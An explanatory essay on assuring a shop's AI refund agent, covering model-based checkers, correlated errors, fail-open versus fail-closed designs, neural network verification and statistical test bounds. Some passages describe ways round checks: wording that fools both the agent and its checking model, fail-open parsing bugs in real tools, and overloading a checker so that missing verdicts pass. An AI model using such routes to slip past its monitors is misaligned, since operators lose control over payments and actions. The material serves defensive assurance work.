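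Some of the facts needed for checking also become available late. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can certify an agent as safe, because different judgements depend on information from different stages. Software can compare a plan with the policy before the agent acts, but it can judge the state of the world only after observing it, and some dangers appear only during the action. They admit that one component could contain all these stages, so their argument is for checking at several moments. In the shop, code can compare a decision with the policy when the reply arrives, but it has to look for an earlier refund at the moment of payment.

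Narrower rules can still capture much of what the shop means by "safe". *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight rules for a refund agent. Code could check several of them from a log, such as the rules that the agent must look up the order before judging it and must refund exactly the authorised amount. But checking another rule, that the reply must assert only what the agent's observations support, requires someone or something to understand the reply.

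The shop can avoid that last problem by never showing customers the model's own words. Staff write a fixed sentence for each kind of decision, and the customer receives one of them. The model's reason goes into the record for clerks. "The component gives no unsafe advice" then becomes a capability-bound constraint, as long as staff have written the sentences carefully. The service is less helpful, though, because the customer who asks about her lamp now has to wait for a person to answer.

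### When another model does the checking

If the shop wants free text or needs to check whether a decision fits the policy, it can use a second model to check the output. This is weaker than a code check because the second model can wrongly return a "pass", even if code blocks every reply without one.

The usual calculation looks reassuring. If 1% of replies are unsafe and the checker catches 95% of those, then

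1% × 5% = 0.05%

of replies are unsafe and get through, or 5 in 10,000. The formula is correct only if 5% is the checker's miss rate on the unsafe replies that this component actually produces. A miss rate from some other collection of unsafe replies may be much too low.

Suppose that unsafe replies come in two kinds, obvious and subtle. The checker catches 99% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. In a vendor's test set, only 7% of the unsafe replies are subtle, so the checker catches about 95% overall. The refund component, however, is a capable model that seldom makes obvious mistakes. Of the 100 unsafe replies it produces in 10,000, 20 are subtle:

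| Kind of unsafe reply | Produced | Missed by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 0.8 |
| Subtle | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 12.8 |

About 0.13% of replies are now unsafe and get through, more than twice the advertised rate, and nearly all of them are subtle ones. An attacker who has found a wording that fools both models will use only that wording, so the relevant miss rate for an attacker's messages is at least 60%.

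There is good evidence that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. This was more common among models that were individually accurate, and among those that shared a developer or underlying architecture. That suggests a checker from another vendor would help, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models judging other models' answers, found that judges from different vendors shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. The shop can reasonably choose a different vendor for its checker, but it shouldn't assume that this makes the errors independent.

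Adding more checkers has the same limitation. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, but if both miss the same 12 subtle replies, the second does not help catch them. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster "decision model". The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when allowed more effort on each answer. The study measured errors against human ratings, and unstated conventions or disagreements among the raters may explain some of them.

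When code can check a rule, a model may check it far less accurately. Kutomanov reports a comparison from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A model judged that 65.7% of replies obeyed all ten, but checking with code showed that only 21.3% did. The judge therefore caught at most 44% of the replies that broke a rule, far below 95%.

The shop can estimate the miss rate that matters to it by running the checker on its own component's known mistakes. A clerk already finds some of these by judging 500 claims every month. But if the component makes ten mistakes in a month's sample, a year's samples will contain only 120, and few of those may be the kind an attacker would look for.

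### Failing open and failing closed

A checker sometimes returns no verdict because the connection drops, the vendor's service is down, or the reply is unreadable. A component fails open if it continues without a verdict, and fails closed if it refuses or stops.

Programs often fail open by accident. STORM, a research tool that writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests an answer beginning with "Yes" or "No". According to Weng and colleagues, the code rejects the topic only if the answer starts with exactly "No", so any other text counts as approval. They also found this problem in Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, where an optional checker asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. The checker treats an empty answer, an unreadable answer or a failed request as permission. Two later safeguards would stop the action if the checker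 reported an error, but the checker always reports an approval instead.

Leoveanu-Condrei's 2025 contract layer can fail open by design. A failed contract should never stop the system, so the component may return the raw output after the last attempt fails. This is sensible for a program that suggests titles for holiday photos, but the refund component would pay out refunds that had failed the contract on every attempt.

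To fail closed, the shop's code should pay a claim only if the decision is exactly "approve" and every check has returned exactly "pass". In any other case, including when no response arrives, it should send the claim to a clerk. Defaulting to "deny" would also protect the shop's money, but it would reject valid claims whenever the vendor had an outage.

Failing closed has a price in good replies that go nowhere. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good replies and gives no verdict on 2% of all replies, whether good or bad. For 10,000 replies, of which 100 are unsafe, the two policies compare as follows:

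| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies that get through, at a 5% miss rate | 7 | 5 |
| Good replies held back | 485 | 683 |

Failing closed stops two more unsafe replies but also holds back 198 more good ones. On these numbers alone, some teams would prefer to fail open. But if a missing verdict counts as approval, an attacker who can overload or confuse the checker can bypass it and raise the 2% to whatever rate they can achieve.

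The checker's false alarms are a larger problem, and they occur under either policy. Holding back 683 of the 9,900 good replies would use up about 34 of the 50 escalations that the purpose clause allows for each 500 claims, leaving the shop only about 16 for claims that the component escalates itself. A stricter checker could therefore put the component in breach of its purpose clause while making every individual payment safer.

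An agent may also never recover from a refusal. In another test by Stettler and colleagues, the policy required the agent to offer two other remedies before paying a refund. Models paid too early in 9 of 30 runs without a guard, and in none when code enforced the order of the steps. The guard blocked an attempt in eight runs, and in six of these the model went on to complete a valid refund. Overall, successful runs rose from 20 to 27. With the company's own product, however, they fell from 25 to 24. The guard stopped every premature payment in both cases, but its effect on overall success was inconsistent, and 30 runs are too few to show whether it helps agents complete the task.

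### Meaning and effect clauses for the refund component

The shop adds one field to its schema, the ground for the decision, with four permitted values: "damaged", "missing", "returned" and "unclear". It then writes these clauses:

> **E1** is capability-bound. The component can send the payment service an order number but no amount. The service pays the recorded price, less any earlier refund for that order, and pays at most £2,000 a day on the component's requests. **E2** is capability-bound. Customers receive a sentence that staff wrote for that decision and ground, and only staff can see the model's reason. **E3** is code-checked. An approval passes only if the amount in the reply equals the price paid and the records support the ground. For "returned", the warehouse must have received the goods; for "missing", the carrier must have no record of delivery; for "damaged", the customer must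 have sent a photograph. No approval passes on the ground "unclear". **E4** is model-checked. A model from a second vendor reads the message, the order record and the returns policy, and answers "pass" or "fail". **E5** is prompt-only. The prompt includes an instruction to escalate any claim that the policy does not settle. The component pays only if E3 and E4 both return "pass". In every other case, including an error or no answer, the claim goes to a clerk.

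The payment service ignores the amount in the reply, but the reply still includes one because a wrong amount is a useful warning. The daily limit caps the losses from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If a software update made the component approve everything, the shop would lose at most £2,000 before the next morning.

The reply about the lampshade now fails two checks. The requested payment is £400, but the customer paid £40, and the warehouse never received the lamp described as returned. Even if both checks were broken, E1 would limit the payment to £40.

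A more plausible mistake passes more of the checks. The component gives "damaged" as the ground and £40 as the amount, and the customer has sent a genuine photograph of the crack. E3 passes because every record agrees. The right decision is still "escalate", but only E4 and E5 can stop the payment, and both depend on a model's reading of the policy. If the two models misread it in the same way, the shop pays £40 where a clerk might have offered £15, and it will probably never notice unless the claim is among the 500 that the clerk reviews that month.

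## What proofs and tests can guarantee

Most of the component's payments are not in the clerk's monthly sample, so the shop has to judge them from other evidence, and the kind of evidence determines what it can claim about those payments.

A proof supports a statement about every case in a defined set, such as "The payment service never pays more than the customer paid." A single exception would refute it. A test on a random sample supports a statement about a rate, such as "The component wrongly pays fewer than 1 claim in 200," with a stated confidence and only for the mix of claims that the sample came from. Neither a proof nor a test is enough to support "The component is safe enough to pay customers without a clerk." Someone has to argue for that from proofs, tests and assumptions together, in a document called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety. In the car industry,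 according to Salay and Czarnecki, a safety case lists the hazards and traces each one through goals and requirements to the test results. It must also include an argument that the list of hazards is complete enough.

A vendor who calls a component "verified" may mean any of these, so a buyer should ask which.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and mathematicians can prove things about it as they can about any other program. The standard example is local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input leave the answer alone. Take a classifier f that gives each class a score, an input x₀ and a radius ε. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

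for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, f ranks the same class first for x as for x₀

This follows the form of Hoare's specifications, with a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. Suppose x₀ is a small colour picture made of 3,072 brightness values, and ε is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ pictures. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all.

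The main technique is bound propagation: software works out the range of values that each part of the network can take, layer by layer. An invented network with two inputs and two neurons shows how:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
score = a − b

A positive score means "damaged". For the input (20, 10), a is 30, b is 10 and the score is 20. Does the score stay positive if each input may change by up to 6?

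1. The first input lies between 14 and 26, and the second between 4 and 16.
2. Their sum lies between 18 and 42, so a does too. Their difference lies between −2 and 22, so b lies between 0 and 22.
3. The score is therefore at least 18 − 22 = −4 and at most 42 − 0 = 42.

The range includes negative scores, so it doesn't settle the question. But the range is too wide, because a can't be 18 while b is 22. The first input must be 14 for a to be 18, and 26 for b to be 22.

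A better verifier keeps the formulas and splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 8. If x₁ is smaller, b is 0 and the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 18. The score is therefore at least 8 for every input in the range. If the inputs could change by 12, the verifier would find a counterexample such as (20, −2), which scores −4.

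Splitting cases also makes verification require a lot of computation. Each neuron whose output could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion.

### What current verifiers attempt

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes that year's 25 benchmarks. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Seven tools finished. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with case splitting.

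Four of the benchmarks show the range of sizes:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Tools entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 7 of 7 |
| ACAS Xu | Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 7 of 7 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 2 of 7 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 | 4 of 7 |

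A verification tool can enter a benchmark without solving it. The problems it does solve may also be easy, even when the network is large. For example, some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change.

The ViT benchmark is the most relevant to language models, which are also transformers. To make verification feasible, its networks were limited to two or three layers, and one standard operation was replaced. They classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model from the Richard Feynman experiment, has 235 billion parameters, about three million times as many as these networks. It also runs once for every token, and each run depends on the tokens before it. Wooding (2026) announced the next competition for July 2026 in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, so tools may have improved since, but they would have to improve enormously to verify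 a model of this size.

Some results from these tools are weaker than proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and can report that a property holds with "high confidence" without proving it. NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only a probability. Even a proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. PyRAT is designed to allow for this rounding.

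### Why "never gives harmful advice" has no formula

Faster verifiers would still need a property to prove. In the competition, a property is a set of inequalities on the network's numeric inputs and outputs. Such inequalities can express some useful rules. One benchmark checks that a network used in a database gives a larger estimate for a larger input. If the shop used a small network to score fraud risk, it could ask for a similar proof that the score never falls when a customer's number of earlier refunds rises and nothing else changes.

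A formula for "harmful" advice could use only the question and the answer. The same exchange about a cracked lamp can be harmless in one home and deadly in another, depending on whether the lamp has an exposed wire, so no inequality about the model's outputs can express the difference.

The precondition is also a problem for text. Local robustness is a sensible demand on an image classifier because changing every pixel by one step leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no comparable measure of a small change. "The lamp is now working" and "The lamp is not working" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. Bensalem and colleagues point out that existing methods can certify a language model against a limited amount of noise in its tokens, but not against rewordings that keep the meaning.

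One way round this is to use a second network to define the difficult term. For example, one benchmark in the competition tests a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can calculate the vehicle's distance from the picture, so a second network estimates it, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The shop could similarly try to prove that no reply ever gets a high score from a harm classifier. The proof would be valid, but it would not show whether the classifier recognises harm.

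### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part research programme for AI with much stronger guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

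In principle this deals with the cracked lamp, because the world model could include the wiring and the customer. But people dispute whether anyone can write such a model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof covers only the symbols in the model. He thought that for something as complicated as a human body, people have neither a precise enough model nor the measurements to feed into it.

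Supporters can answer that a world model needn't be exact. It can allow for every outcome that might happen, and the certificate will hold as long as the actual outcome is one of these. But Bensalem and colleagues argue that anyone who certifies an action before observing the world must either assume the world's state or plan for the worst case, which would rule out nearly every useful action. For example, a shop that had to allow for every possible lamp, customer and room could never tell anyone that a lamp was safe to use.

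The objection is more serious for some properties than for others. The shop can write the model of the order database and payment code that it needs to prove the payment service never pays more than the recorded price. Proving that advice never hurts a customer would require a model of customers' homes. The critics are right about properties of this kind, which cover most of what people fear from AI systems.

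### What a run of clean tests supports

When nobody can write a proof, testing can still put a statistical limit on the failure rate. Suppose the component fails on a share p of claims. The chance that n independent, randomly chosen claims all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, 3,000 claims would all pass only about 5% of the time. A tester who sees all 3,000 pass can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

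To get the bound for any n, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. To support the conclusion that the failure rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million tests without a failure. At the clerk's pace of 500 claims a month, 3,000 tests take six months and 3 million take 500 years.

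If some tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the bound through a longer calculation based on the same idea. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and eight failures raise it to about 0.48%. The monthly review can establish little by itself. If the clerk finds 10 wrong decisions among 500, the component has kept to its 2% limit, but the evidence supports only a rate below about 3.4%.

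The shop must set the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 3,000 clean results in a row, it will eventually succeed even with a component that fails more than 0.1% of the time. Vin and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the number of simulations before they start.

### What voids the bound

The calculation relies on conditions that can fail without anyone noticing.

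The bound applies only to the mix of claims the shop sampled and the model it tested, so it depends on assumptions A2 and A5.

Engineers can also invalidate the bound by reusing test claims after rewriting the prompt to fix a failure. The revised component may pass only because they adjusted it to those claims, so they need new ones.

Nor does the bound hold against an adversary, who chooses messages instead of drawing them at random.

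The tests may also be less independent than they look. The shop's determinism test sends 200 claims 20 times each, for a total of 4,000 requests. A component that misreads a claim will often misread it again, so these requests provide about as much evidence about its error rate as 200 tests would. Even if every decision were right, the results would support an upper bound of about 1.5% on the error rate, not 0.075%.

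Finally, whoever judges the results can make mistakes. If the judge catches only a share s of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × s). After 3,000 apparently clean tests, the shop can claim a failure rate below 0.2% if the judge catches half of the failures, but only below 1% if the judge catches a tenth. A model used as the judge may miss the same problems the component does. If the shop doesn't know s, it can't claim any bound.

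### Combining guarantees for parts

Owners of agents that work through many steps would often like to calculate the reliability of the whole task from tests of each step. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, all 20 steps succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If nothing is known about how failures are related, the probability is still at least 80%, because the chance that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the 20 failure rates, which is 20%.

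Confidence in the guarantee also shrinks as parts are combined. Vin and colleagues combine two parts with guarantees p₁ and p₂ into a guarantee of p₁ + p₂ − 1 and multiply their confidence levels, assuming the evidence for each part is independent. If testers established each of the 20 steps with 95% confidence, their confidence in the combined 80% guarantee would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To keep the combined confidence at 95%, they would need about 600 clean tests for each step instead of 300.

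Testing the parts separately therefore takes 12,000 tests to support a guarantee of 80%, while 300 clean end-to-end runs of the whole agent would support 99%. Combining results from separate parts needs a justification other than the number of tests.

When engineers verify each part of a system separately, a change to one part doesn't invalidate the evidence about the others. They can also prove properties of some parts and test the rest. Vin and colleagues did this with their software, ScenicProver. For a car that must brake for the vehicle ahead, they proved that the final safety filter always orders full braking when the measured distance is too small. The sensor makers' guarantees covered 35% of situations, so the researchers counted those as successes and ran all their simulations on the rest.

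| Case | Whole-system tests or no use of sensor guarantees | Proofs and tests combined | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

Both methods had eight hours of simulation. For the car, the combined method beat the simpler one's final result in 15 minutes.

The refund component could gain in the same way. Suppose ordinary code that the shop has proved correct decides 35% of claims. If the shop has time to judge 300 claims by hand, it can draw about 460 at random, count as correct the 160 or so that the code decides, and judge only the rest. If all of those pass, the bound falls from 1% to 0.65%.

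ScenicProver also prints an assurance case, a tree that shows how the final figure follows from each proof, test and assumption. The software checks the reasoning but not the assumptions. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time, on the grounds that someone could measure it. If braking worked as expected only 90% of the time, the tree would look the same but its conclusion would be wrong.

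Writing the proofs for the car by hand took a long time. For the drone, the researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, write them in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the statements to prove, and a conventional program, Lean, checks every step, so the researchers didn't have to trust the model. This is a good use of an unreliable component because a wrong proof only means another attempt.

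### Whether an agent needs three layers

Bensalem and colleagues argue for checking an agent at several moments, and they assign the checks to three fixed layers. A user layer checks the plan beforehand, an operational layer checks current conditions, and a functional layer supervises the agent's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

If the user, operational and functional layers succeed with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, all three succeed with a probability of at least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2. The paper's illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92% give a lower bound of 77%. The exact probability is p_U, times the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer does, times the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both others do. With further illustrative values, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%.

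The worked example contains errors. The paper gives a tighter "lower bound" of 83.0% by adding back the runs in which two layers fail together. This adds back too much for runs in which all three fail, so the result is an upper bound, and the paper's own exact calculation gives 82.6%. That figure also contradicts the 85.7%, although both are supposed to be exact for the same robot. The 82.6% is based on the first two layers failing together in 2% of runs, while the 85.7% implies 4.3%. These errors don't undermine the general method, but they make the example's numbers unreliable.

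The paper also makes the bolder claim that safe agents require this architecture. Its proof shows that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages either breaks one of three conditions or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component. The second possibility makes the claim hard to refute, since any single checker that works would count as containing all three stages. The paper argues for keeping the stages separate so that outsiders can audit each one, which is sensible but falls well short of showing that separation is necessary.

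The conditions can also be challenged. One requires the agent's authorisation to be settled before it observes anything, on the grounds that actions can't be undone. That reason only supports checking before the agent acts, and an agent can often observe without acting. The refund component has to read the order record before anyone can tell whether the policy authorises a refund. Another condition concerns the path of a moving machine, so it doesn't apply to a payment. Three layers may suit a robot in a care home, but for the refund component, checks when the reply arrives and at the moment of payment give the same protection.

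Bensalem and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities properly for language-model agents, because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones and layers that share a model may fail together. They describe their formulas as a target for certification.

### From a system's target to a component's

The calculations so far have worked from the parts to the whole, but a buyer usually starts with a limit on how often the whole system may fail and needs to know how good the learned part must be. Aviation has long derived failure limits for hardware this way. For conventional software, it prescribes careful development rather than a failure probability.

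Pai extends the method to a learned component that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. If the pilot misses a sign, the system should alert them. A missed alert counts as a minor failure. Engineers divide the permitted failures among the parts of the system and allow the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector sees 12 images of each sign as the aircraft approaches, and the system confirms the sign if the network recognises it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more. If m is the chance of failing on one image, and the images are independent, then

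P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to m = 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, at which the system would miss about 1 sign in 20,000. To measure the network's error rate closely enough, to within 1.2 percentage points, testers would need about 26,400 independent images.

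A system whose network fails on one image in ten appears to almost never fail only because the calculation assumes that failures on different images are independent. Pai admits that this assumption is false, since the 12 images show the same sign in the same weather. Suppose one sign in ten is dirty, and the network misses dirty signs in every image but recognises all others. The network meets the 10% requirement exactly, but the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

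Pai replies that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished system on realistic sequences of images. That is the right safeguard, but the per-image target then can't replace a test of the original limit. By the rule of three (3/n), such a test needs about 15,000 failure-free, independent taxi operations, each with its own sign. The per-image target is still useful for rejecting a bad network early. The method also leaves out false alarms, so Pai calls the present requirements too optimistic.

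The shop could make the same mistake with its second model. If it accepts at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000 claims and believes the checking model misses 5% of wrong approvals, it would let the component wrongly approve up to 2% of claims. If the checking model actually misses 60% of this component's wrong approvals, that limit falls to about 0.17%, so the shop has to measure the component and the checking model together.

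### An evidence clause for the refund component

The shop now adds a clause that ties each promise to the evidence behind it:

For each release of the payment code, a proof checker must accept a proof that, for every request the component can send, the payment service pays no more than the recorded price less earlier refunds, and no more than £2,000 a day in total. The proof assumes that the order records are correct and that the database and compiler work as documented. Before each release, the shop also tests the whole component, including both models and all checks, without paying anyone. The test uses 3,000 claims drawn at random from the last three months, one per customer, none of which engineers used in development. A clerk who has not seen the results decides which claims deserve payment. A second clerk judges 300 of the claims again, and the shop adjusts the result for any errors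 the first clerk missed. If the component would wrongly pay more than 8 claims, the shop does not release it. The test result lapses if the returns policy, the prompt or either model changes, or if assumption A1, A2 or A5 fails, and it does not cover messages from people searching for a weakness. A single document, the assurance case, lists the hazards and links each to a proof, a test or an assumption. It also gives the name of the person who must confirm each assumption and the date of the last check.

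If the test finds 8 or fewer wrong payments and the clerk's judgements are right, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that the component wrongly pays fewer than 1 claim in 200. The test covers the whole component because separate figures for the two models would not show how often both make the same mistake.

The proof is feasible because the payment service is ordinary code and the property only involves comparing a few numbers. Qin and colleagues proved far more about their serving engine. Proving that the component pays only valid claims would be much harder, since a customer can send a genuine photograph of someone else's broken lamp.

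The 1 in 200 figure does not apply to a fraudster who has found wording that fools both models, but the proved per-order and daily limits still hold.
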